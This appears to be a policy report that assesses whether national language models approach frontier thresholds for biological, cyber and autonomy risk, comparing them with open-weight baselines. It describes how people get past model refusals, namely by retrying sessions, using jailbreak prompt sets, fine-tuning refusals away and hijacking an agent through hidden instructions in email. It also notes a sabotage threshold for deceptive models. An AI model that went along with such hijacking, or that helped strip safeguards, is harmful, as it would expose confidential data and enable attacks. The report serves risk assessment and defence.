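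OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI rates a model "High", one level below "Critical", if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, a High model in biology gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a High model automates either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice.

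OpenAI compares models with a 2021 baseline, so a national model could reach OpenAI's High level and still add little to what people can already download. Anthropic makes a similar comparison for new weapons, and its example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

The wording also leaves a lot to judgement. The commentary argues that OpenAI's biology threshold could mean helping one novice in 10,000 or all of them, and it calls the cybersecurity wording vague. A government that copied these definitions into its own rules would have to decide what they mean before its testers could say whether a model had passed.

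### When developers began to treat models as hazardous

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections (ASL-3) because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for help with known weapons. The protections include filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security around the weights. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having High capability in biology. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models could meaningfully help novices develop weapons.

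These dates therefore mark when developers stopped being confident that their models fell short, which doesn't establish that the models could help a novice build a weapon. Models may have gained that ability later, or earlier if testers failed to bring out the full ability of previous models. OpenAI had judged o3, released in April 2025, to be below its High threshold.

Frontier models reached High in cybersecurity a few months after they did in biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, put frontier models "solidly below" High. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag exercises that month, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version for programmers, scored 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that by December OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High.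 OpenAI later rated several models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and has since announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in a newer system. December 2025 is therefore a reasonable, if slightly early, date for when the frontier reached High.

### Adding the lag

The table adds steady lags of 6, 12 and 24 months to the developers' dates.

| Date at the frontier | 6 months behind | 12 months behind | 24 months behind |
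|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | November 2025 | May 2026 | May 2027 |
| Biology: July 2025 (ChatGPT Agent) | January 2026 | July 2026 | July 2027 |
| Cybersecurity: December 2025 (OpenAI plans for High) | June 2026 | December 2026 | December 2027 |

By December 2026, a programme less than 17 months behind would have passed both biology dates, if it had recently released a model. A programme 12 months behind would be reaching the cybersecurity date about now. A programme 24 months behind would have at least five months before the first biology date, but most governments would need more than five months to set up a testing institute.

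The South Korean models' estimated lags on the Intelligence Index indicate when the frontier was at their level, which can be compared with the same dates. K-EXAONE 2.0 matches the frontier just before the release of Claude Opus 4, while A.X K2 and Solar Open 2 match the frontier after both biology dates. Motif 3 matches the frontier of January 2026, which is after both biology dates and the cybersecurity date.

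A modest error in the dates would change these placements. If frontier models could not really help novices until November 2025, six months after Anthropic's announcement, only Motif 3 would be past the biology threshold. The lag estimates could also be off by a few months, so the dates are not precise enough to show whether K-EXAONE, A.X K2 or Solar Open 2 has passed it.

### Why matching on general benchmarks is not enough

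The calendar also depends on the assumption that a model with the general ability of an older frontier model has the same dangerous skills. But a single skill can improve quickly: OpenAI's capture-the-flag score nearly tripled between August and November 2025. At the average pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the frontier would have risen by only about 7 points on the Intelligence Index in three months, or a fifth of GPT-5's score. A national programme that gained those 7 points through better translation and long-document reading would not have gained the same hacking skill.

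A model's test results can vary even within one field. OpenAI found that its open-weight model gpt-oss answered written biology questions very well but fell far short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. A government that tested only knowledge would have overestimated the model. OpenAI's earlier work had also shown that web browsing substantially improves results on biology tests, so a national model that scores poorly on its own may do better once a user connects it to a search engine.

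Some evidence, however, suggests that general ability is a good guide to ability in biology. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology-related material in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction. But this is one comparison within one company, and a model trained on a very different mix of data might fit the pattern less well.

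The most direct evidence on models behind the frontier comes from tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. A version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately trained to be dangerous did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. So in mid-2025, one of the best open-weight models was only slightly behind a model that OpenAI considered below High. The gap may have been even smaller, because OpenAI did not give DeepSeek's model the same extra training. These tests show that a model behind the frontier can be close in biology, but they did not include any of today's national models.

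### What novices could do in a real laboratory

The thresholds matter only if models at that level really help people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether such models help novices with laboratory work. The trial started a month after Claude Opus 4 came out and used the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their safety filters. The South Korean models roughly match the frontier models of mid-2025 in general capability, so the trial is the best available guide to what a national model could do for a novice today.

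The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly divided 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, into two groups. Both could search the internet, but only one could use language models. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using the models. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. They knew the goal of each task but received no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

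The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily explain that difference (P = 0.759).

Several secondary results lean towards a benefit. In the group with language models, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also compatible with a moderate hindrance.

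The trial was too small to rule out an important effect on the main result. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to finish, but far fewer did. If language models had doubled the odds of success, from the observed 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Heavy users of the models did no better at growing cells than light users.

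A real attack would be harder than the trial in some ways, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials and never had to join the tasks into one continuous process. But someone with more training than these novices could catch a model's mistakes, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer of them. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. One of the two funders on the advisory board was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, although funders had no authority over the design.

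The UK study of written protocols suggests a larger effect than the laboratory trial does. If a fifth of its internet-only group had succeeded, its odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that people using models succeeded about 2.7 times as often, just above the top of the laboratory trial's interval. If models do help more with planning than with laboratory work, they are more useful to someone who has laboratory skills but no plan than to a complete beginner.

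### Cyberattacks with cheap open models

In cybersecurity, investigators can study real attacks as well as experiments. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on November 24, 2026, describes a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model search for weaknesses, attempt to break in and learn from failure with little human direction. Developers designed the frameworks for security professionals who test their clients' defences.

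Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC blamed the rise on the frameworks being combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to closed models. Attackers reportedly used Artex, the framework attracting the most attention, in an October breach of the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The frameworks are faster and more thorough than people working without such tools, and they are cheap to run against many targets.

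The NCSC also found that none of the weaknesses was new and that standard security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The frameworks generate a lot of suspicious traffic, so defenders can spot them, although the agency expects that future versions may generate less. But David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, has warned that AI is likely to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

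An attacker may need to contribute little to an AI-assisted hack. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to the organisation's database. CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Its analyst Eric Loui said that many get by with older models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refuses, the attacker can start a new session and try again.

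These attacks show that a model far behind the frontier can cause harm. It is less clear whether they meet OpenAI's definition of High. An organisation with a well-known, unpatched flaw is hardly a "reasonably hardened" target. But an agent that finds and exploits a flaw by itself in 90 minutes arguably does automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. On that reading, an older model with a good framework might qualify as High, even though OpenAI considered the whole frontier well short of that level in August 2025. Testers therefore have to examine the model with the kind of framework attackers use.

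The evidence does not show how much of the rise comes from models behind the frontier. Neither Johnson nor Martin gives the number of incidents or separates attacks that used open models from those that used stolen or resold access to closed ones. The timing of the rise is also uncertain. According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering when the NCSC launched its annual review on November 3. Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise dating back to September.

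Attackers also misuse the strongest closed models. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, the accounts' users had used AI at every stage of an attack, from choosing a target to causing the final damage. Nobody can monitor open-weight models this way, so comparisons based on reported cases will tend to undercount attacks that use them.

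### Autonomy

Thresholds for autonomy concern what a model might do with little human direction. Anthropic has one for AI that can automate AI research. A model would reach this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation of research had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, the company announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes its explanation that it based the decision on its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models".

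No released model therefore provides a starting date for estimating when national models will be capable of automated research. If Mythos 5.2 falls short of that capability, a national model that trails it by a year or more almost certainly does too.

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage depends on a model's position as well as its ability. It applies when people rely heavily on a model that has wide access to sensitive systems and at least a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. Anthropic expects this to concern mainly AI inside the leading AI companies for now, but says the threshold could later apply to systems in government. A ministry could therefore bring a moderately capable model closer to the threshold just by giving it more access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's own models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but concedes that these abilities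 might be stronger than Anthropic believes. This is mildly reassuring about weaker models, provided their developers have not trained them in unusual ways.

### Where today's national models stand

In biology, the strongest national models are near the threshold for helping novices with known weapons. On general ability, K-EXAONE 2.0 is just below where the frontier was on the developers' dates, and A.X K2, Solar Open 2 and Motif 3 are above it. But those dates were precautionary, and the trial found that models at about this level gave at most modest help. This verdict deserves low confidence because no government appears to have published a biology test of any of the four. K2-V2 from the United Arab Emirates is more clearly below the threshold, because it scores less than half as high as o3, which OpenAI placed below High. Apertus is probably below it too, but that is a guess because there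 is no comparable score. All of these models are much further from the threshold for new weapons.

In cybersecurity, K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2 and Solar Open 2 are probably below OpenAI's High level. Their general ability is close to that of GPT-5, which came out when OpenAI still considered the frontier solidly below High. This conclusion is most certain for K-EXAONE, whose weak results on command-line work suggest that it lacks some of the necessary skills. Poor results are more informative than good ones, since OpenAI treats failure on its simulated networks as a strong sign that a model cannot carry out attacks alone, but does not treat success as proof that it can. Motif 3's estimated date falls only a month after OpenAI began to plan for High models, which places it near that level, though with much less certainty.

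High is also a demanding standard. If an older DeepSeek model in a good framework can break into a poorly protected organisation, the better South Korean models could probably do the same. That is an inference from their general ability, and a government could check it by running the models in a similar framework against a practice network. It would need to repeat the check on the specialised cybersecurity model that South Korea has commissioned.

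Today's national models are below the autonomy threshold for automating AI research, and this is the most certain of the conclusions. How close they are to the sabotage threshold depends on what governments give them access to. A translation service that sees one document at a time is far below it, but an agent with broad access to a ministry's systems would need its own assessment.

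## What a national model adds to what anyone can already download

Attackers already use older DeepSeek models, which anyone can download, to break into poorly protected organisations, so a South Korean model's ability to do the same is not enough reason to test it thoroughly. To find out what the model changes, a government has to compare it with the tools attackers have now. Most attackers would do better with the leading open-weight models, so K-EXAONE 2.0 probably adds almost nothing to what they can do. The answer can be very different for a model that was trained on restricted data, runs inside government systems or overtakes the open models it used to follow.

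### Choosing the baseline

The choice of baseline can decide the result of a marginal-risk comparison before anyone runs a test. Almost every recent language model looks dangerous compared with web search alone, but almost none does compared with the strongest closed model. Neither baseline matches what a typical attacker can use, because attackers already use language models, and filters and account controls keep much of a closed model's ability out of their reach. The safety non-profit SaferAI could not finish a test of offensive hacking on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026).

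Anyone who downloads open weights avoids such filters and controls, so the best open-weight model is the fairest baseline for most attackers.

Attackers can sometimes use closed models too. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that get past the refusals of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on almost any subject, and some attackers buy resold access to closed models. But a company can fix its model or close an account at any time, so attackers cannot rely on either method. If a government counted closed models as available, the baseline would rise and a national model would add even less.

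The baseline also changes over time. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Raschka uses to compare models from different years. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. A test from early 2026 that found a national model as capable as the best open-weight model would be out of date by now, and would probably overstate what the national model adds.

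### How well safeguards on open models work

Tests of the leading Chinese models show that they refuse dangerous requests inconsistently. If the leading open-weight models refused reliably, a less capable national model that complied could still add risk.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for bypassing refusals. CAISI then gave it ten of the attack-building tasks in ExploitBench, each lasting up to 300 messages, and it never refused. These tasks state no criminal purpose, and security professionals do similar work legitimately, so a model that refuses only when the wording is malicious will not refuse them.

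GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI measured only whether the models answered and how much detail they gave. A detailed answer could still be wrong, so the result does not show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone in a laboratory. In SaferAI's own tests, GLM-5.2 never refused a cybersecurity or biology task.

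*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to build attacks or break into networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's short hacking tasks, mainly those that involved figuring out how a finished program works, but testers easily got past these refusals.

All of these results are for models as their developers released them. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals. A government should therefore assume that attackers can use nearly all the capabilities of the best open-weight models.

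In cybersecurity, that is already a lot:

| Model | ExploitBench score | Average progress through a 32-step network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open, June 2026) | 24% | Step 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open, July 2026) | 32% | Step 17 |
| Strongest American models | – | Step 28.5 |

The ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 is slightly higher than the 21% CAISI had measured on its own. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it access. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average.

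Moonshot then tried a different kind of safeguard, reducing the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored only 33%, so the hacking ability anyone can download still rose a great deal despite Moonshot's attempt to limit it.

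### Two versions of K-EXAONE

K-EXAONE 2.0 is an open-weight model, so an attacker can download it as easily as its Chinese rivals. In LG AI Research's own results, it trails both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which beats it on 19 of the 22 capability tests with about half as many parameters. LG's instructions show K-EXAONE 2.0 running on 16 Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost $32 an hour at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for each of its older chips. An attacker would therefore pay more to run K-EXAONE than Qwen3.5 and get a weaker model.

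Few people seem to have chosen the model for any purpose. Its Hugging Face page showed 3,334 downloads in a month, though that count excludes copies from other sites.

K-EXAONE 2.0 therefore probably adds almost no risk from an attacker who already has free access to these models. There is some doubt because none of the 22 tests measures help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack, and the model could have an unusual strength that LG did not test. But its weak results on command-line work make an advantage in hacking unlikely.

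LG offers K-EXAONE 2.5 to the public through its free API, so the company keeps control of how people use the model. Free access also saves attackers the cost of chips, but the saving is small because other hosts offer strong Chinese models cheaply. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices.

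If K-EXAONE 2.5, a hosted model, is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro at a dangerous task, it adds little risk even if every filter fails. If it is stronger, the added risk depends on LG's filters and account checks. LG reports a large improvement over version 2.0, so the older model's scores are not enough to tell which case applies.

The same reasoning does not apply to Motif 3, whose weights are also public. It scored slightly above DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Intelligence Index, close enough to the baseline that a government would have to test its dangerous capabilities directly before concluding that it adds nothing.

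### Attackers with different alternatives

The best open-weight model is only a default baseline, because some people cannot run it or do not know about it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a potential attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. It recommends that testers write down the profile before they start, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial. This would be especially useful for a ministry testing a model it sponsors, since it could otherwise pick whichever comparison made the model look safest.

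These invented profiles show how much the answer depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | Best alternative | What K-EXAONE 2.0 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group that can rent large servers | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Almost nothing |
| Lone hacker with little money | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a cheap hosted service | Almost nothing |
| Fraudster who writes to Korean victims | Qwen3.5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro | Very little |
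| Clerk on a ministry network that blocks other models | Web search, if the network allows it | Whatever the model can do beyond web search |

The clerk is an example of someone barred from other models. Such people are rarer than they may seem, because anyone can still use weights that are already public, even if a company bans them from its closed model or a government restricts who has access. This would remain true if OpenAI and Anthropic eventually stopped offering their most capable models through an API, which SemiAnalysis' *Korea's Trillion Dollar Sovereign* considers plausible.

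Hardware is a more common obstacle. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. A small national model that runs on a laptop could therefore help someone who cannot run Kimi K3.1 Pro. For this person, the national model should be compared with the best open-weight model of similar size, or with a hosted one they can afford.

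For the same reason, a weak national model has limited security benefits. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. A Korean hospital could also download GLM-5.2, so it would have little reason to choose K-EXAONE 2.0 to help defend its systems.

### A language that other models handle poorly

A national model could write more convincing fraudulent messages than its rivals. Suppose a fraudster sends 10,000 messages, which would fool 50 people if clumsily written and 80 if fluent (these figures are invented). A national model that made the messages fluent would add 30 victims, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at programming.

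This exception hardly applies to Korean. K-EXAONE 2.0 trails both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on all three of LG's Korean benchmarks, though by only a tenth of a point in one comparison with Qwen. The exception is more plausible for smaller languages. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that Malaysia's ILMU outperforms global models on Malay benchmarks, and Apertus covers languages, such as Romansh, that few other developers serve.

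Better language skills help most with fraud and propaganda, which depend on persuading people, and much less with breaking into a server or growing a virus. An attacker who needs both technical and language help can plan the attack with a stronger model and translate the messages with the national one. A short test should therefore compare how persuasively the models write in the national language, along with how well they program.

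Other models' filters may also work badly in a language their developers neglected. Those models would then be easier to misuse, which would raise the baseline and reduce what the national model adds. The benchmark *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) can help measure this problem. Its 1,235 harmful requests vary the language (English or Korean) separately from the setting (American or Korean), so researchers can tell whether a model fails because it understands Korean poorly or because it does not recognise a sensitive Korean subject. Each request has a harmless counterpart with similar keywords, to detect models that refuse anything that sounds alarming.

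On this benchmark, where higher scores mean safer answers, K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 89.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 47.6. Someone seeking harmful help with a Korean target would therefore get it more easily from DeepSeek. But Korean models do not always score higher than foreign ones. The first K-EXAONE scored 60.9, below the 73.2 of the Chinese model GLM-5.1. LG published one overall score for each model, so its figures do not separate the effect of language from that of setting.

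### Restricted data

A national model may be trained on material that no open-weight developer has, such as police files, plans of a power network or unpublished research on pathogens. Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and repeat them. The model's general ability would hardly matter to this risk, because even a weak model could reveal, for example, the location of a backup control room. Even the best open-weight model could not provide the same information, so almost all of the risk would come from the national model.

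Refusal tests can miss this danger. *ROK-FORTRESS* includes requests for sensitive military and infrastructure information because a model that refuses to explain how to do something harmful may still answer a factual question about a secret site. The government has an advantage in testing for this because it can find out which documents went into the training data and ask the model about them. It can also keep the documents out of training and let the model look them up only for authorised users.

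Specialised scientific data is a less clear case. OpenAI's results with gpt-oss suggest that general ability matters more than training on extra published papers. Unpublished laboratory results may matter more, since a model cannot work out every experimental detail from general knowledge. A government that trains a model on such results should treat the model as an exception until experts have tested it, even if it scores badly on everything else.

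### Models inside government systems

Ukraine's national model is meant to support services for citizens and improve the state's internal processes, according to *National Large Language Model* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. If such a model can read a ministry's email and act on it, an outsider might get it to forward confidential files by hiding instructions in a message. Downloading Kimi K3.1 Pro and running it on their own servers would not give attackers that access.

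A national model's risk should be compared with that of the software the ministry would otherwise use. CAISI tested how easily hidden instructions could take control of GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI devised new attacks with an automated system, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models. A national model could be much weaker than GLM-5.2 at hacking and still be easier to hijack, in which case replacing GLM-5.2 with it would add risk.

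Governments can require tests for hijacking when they buy or install a model. NIST describes an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluation during federal procurement. The tests should give the model the same permissions it will have in use, because a hijacked model that can only draft replies is much less dangerous than one that can send them.

### If the leading open releases stop

National models might overtake the open-weight baseline if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that China's open-weight strategy aims to expand global dependence and that its "monetization phase has begun". If developers offered new models only through paid services, they could monitor and ban users, so those models would not be a suitable baseline.

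The old baseline would remain, however, because people could keep running Kimi K3.1 Pro. LG's K-EXAONE gained about 1.3 points a month on the Intelligence Index between its first two versions. At that pace, it would need ten months to close its 13-point gap with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and longer to pass the newer Kimi. The faster progress LG reports for version 2.5 could shorten these times considerably.

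Open-weight models also come from the United States. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on December 1, after the committee had concluded in November that the country lacked a competitive open-weight alternative. Ergo scores 323 on the Progress Index, 14 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best downloadable models would stop improving only if developers in both countries held back stronger releases, and a government would probably notice this months before national models caught up.

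### National models built on foreign weights

Some national models start from weights that a foreign company has already published. AI Singapore makes SEA-LION by training existing models further on text in 13 regional languages and then fine-tuning them, according to Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI is in turn built on SEA-LION. Twimbit's *National LLMs are not built to win benchmarks* identifies the original models as Alibaba's Qwen for SEA-LION and Google's Gemma 2 for Sahabat-AI. The two accounts could both be right if Sahabat-AI started from a Gemma-based version of SEA-LION, which is possible because AI Singapore has used several base models.

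These models inherit most of their abilities from the original, which anyone can download. A version that has only learned more Indonesian should therefore add very little to the risk of cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is probably the strongest argument for light checks.

Models adapted from an existing base model can also inherit its flaws. Tse and colleagues warn that many applications can fail in the same way when they share a base model, and that a correction reaches each application only if its developer adopts it. Political bias can carry over too. NIST found censorship in DeepSeek's models, so a ministry that adapted one would need to check for it.

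Safeguards are less likely to survive further training. Tse and colleagues note that training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so even if the original model refuses most malicious requests, the national version may not. Resistance to hidden instructions does not reliably carry over either, because it depends on the new training and on the tools the model can use.

Capability results for the original model carry over better, provided the new training was about language or local knowledge. They give a reasonable first estimate that a short automated test can confirm. They are not enough if the developer also trained the model in hacking, biology or tool use, and how much such training can raise a model's abilities is a separate empirical question. Even the same weights can behave differently in another setting, and CAISI warns that tests of GLM-5.2 through a commercial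 API may give different results from its own.

A government can reuse test results only if someone has tested the original model and published the findings. CAISI's and AISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't directly help a government whose model is based on Qwen or Gemma. Publication can also take much longer than testing. In Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3, however, came out a week after the model's release. Ten governments already share evaluation methods, so a country with a model based on Qwen could ask one of the others for help.

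### Risk at home and abroad

Light checks are easiest to justify for harms that attackers can attempt from anywhere. K-EXAONE 2.0 and language adaptations such as SEA-LION are unlikely to give a criminal group in another country an ability it could not download elsewhere, so foreign governments have little reason to demand full tests of them. They would have more reason to ask about Motif 3, because it is close to the baseline and could become the best tool for some tasks.

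The home government faces additional risks. A Malay model that doesn't raise the worldwide danger of cyberattacks could still increase fraud in Malaysia, and a leak of Ukrainian state records would mainly hurt Ukrainians. The usual light checks would miss both because they measure general capability and offensive content. A government could add tests for leaked data, hijacking and persuasive fraud without human trials or weeks of expert red-teaming. It would need experts mainly for models with unusual scientific data or broad access to government systems.

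## How far fine-tuning can raise a released model

A test before release measures a model as its developer ships it, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further. In 2025 OpenAI further trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, to see how dangerous it could become. The training made gpt-oss much more useful for biology, mainly because it stopped refusing and got better at using a web browser, but hardly improved its hacking. A year later, further training by Moonshot raised Kimi K3's score on a hacking test from 33% to 81%. The gain depends on how much training a model has already had and who trains it next, so no single safety margin suits every case.

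### Removing refusals and adding skill

Further training can remove refusals, so that a model answers requests it used to decline, or add skill, so that it succeeds at tasks it used to fail. Suppose a model can solve 30 of 100 hacking exercises but declines 20 of those 30 because they look malicious. It scores 10. Removing the refusals would raise its score to 30, but to score higher it would have to learn to solve exercises it now fails.

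Refusals are the easier of the two to change. Attackers can undo a model's safety training or delete the code that blocks harmful uses, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many users have neither the skill nor a reason to do this, so the report focuses on highly motivated attackers.

Researchers have tried to build models that resist such changes. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes defences that keep a model from complying with harmful requests and others that make it useless once it complies, and concludes that both erode as training continues. Whoever holds the weights decides what to train on and for how long, so governments should expect attackers to remove a model's refusals, and should test what it can do without them.

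### How OpenAI designed its worst-case study

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI asked how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and how far stronger methods could improve it after release. The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. It then took the attacker's role and fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods.

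OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss only to stop refusing unsafe requests. That version refused almost none of them and kept its general ability. OpenAI trained other versions further, either in biology with a web browser or in hacking with a command line. It left AI research ability out of the study because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level there and a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

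For comparison, OpenAI used a version of its closed model o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a closed model. It also tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It gave these three no extra training, so their worst-case scores could be higher.

### What the extra training did for biology

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own:

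| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how (Tacit Knowledge) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published protocols (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats (Gryphon Free Response) | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
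| Mistakes in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | Worse | Better than all three |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused the questions. The fine-tuned version beat the human experts, who scored about 20%. A government that had tested only the released version would have missed that the model could be fine-tuned to outperform experts on this test.

Finding mistakes in protocols was harder to teach. OpenAI wrote training material for this skill, but the model still scored below the human standard of 54%, which about one expert in five reaches. Taking the model's most common answer over many attempts at the same question did not help either.

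The fine-tuned model kept its small lead over DeepSeek's model in the SecureBio tests even when OpenAI estimated how DeepSeek's model would score with browsing. OpenAI based the estimate on tests of a Perplexity research tool that appears to be built on DeepSeek's R1. Much of gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models seems to have come from the extra training and the browser. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level gpt-oss reached without them.

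### Why hacking hardly improved

For hacking, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model's score on those rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed at or below o3's level. On five simulated networks, four of them easy, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI compared gpt-oss's hacking ability only with o3's, so the study does not show how gpt-oss ranked against the three Chinese models.

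The two changes that had helped most in biology made little difference here. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking exercises, so removing refusals couldn't help. It didn't use the browser in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and dropping promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in these general skills before release, so more training could add little.

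OpenAI tried several other ways to improve the model's hacking, including training it on a stronger model's successful solutions and letting it choose among several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points.

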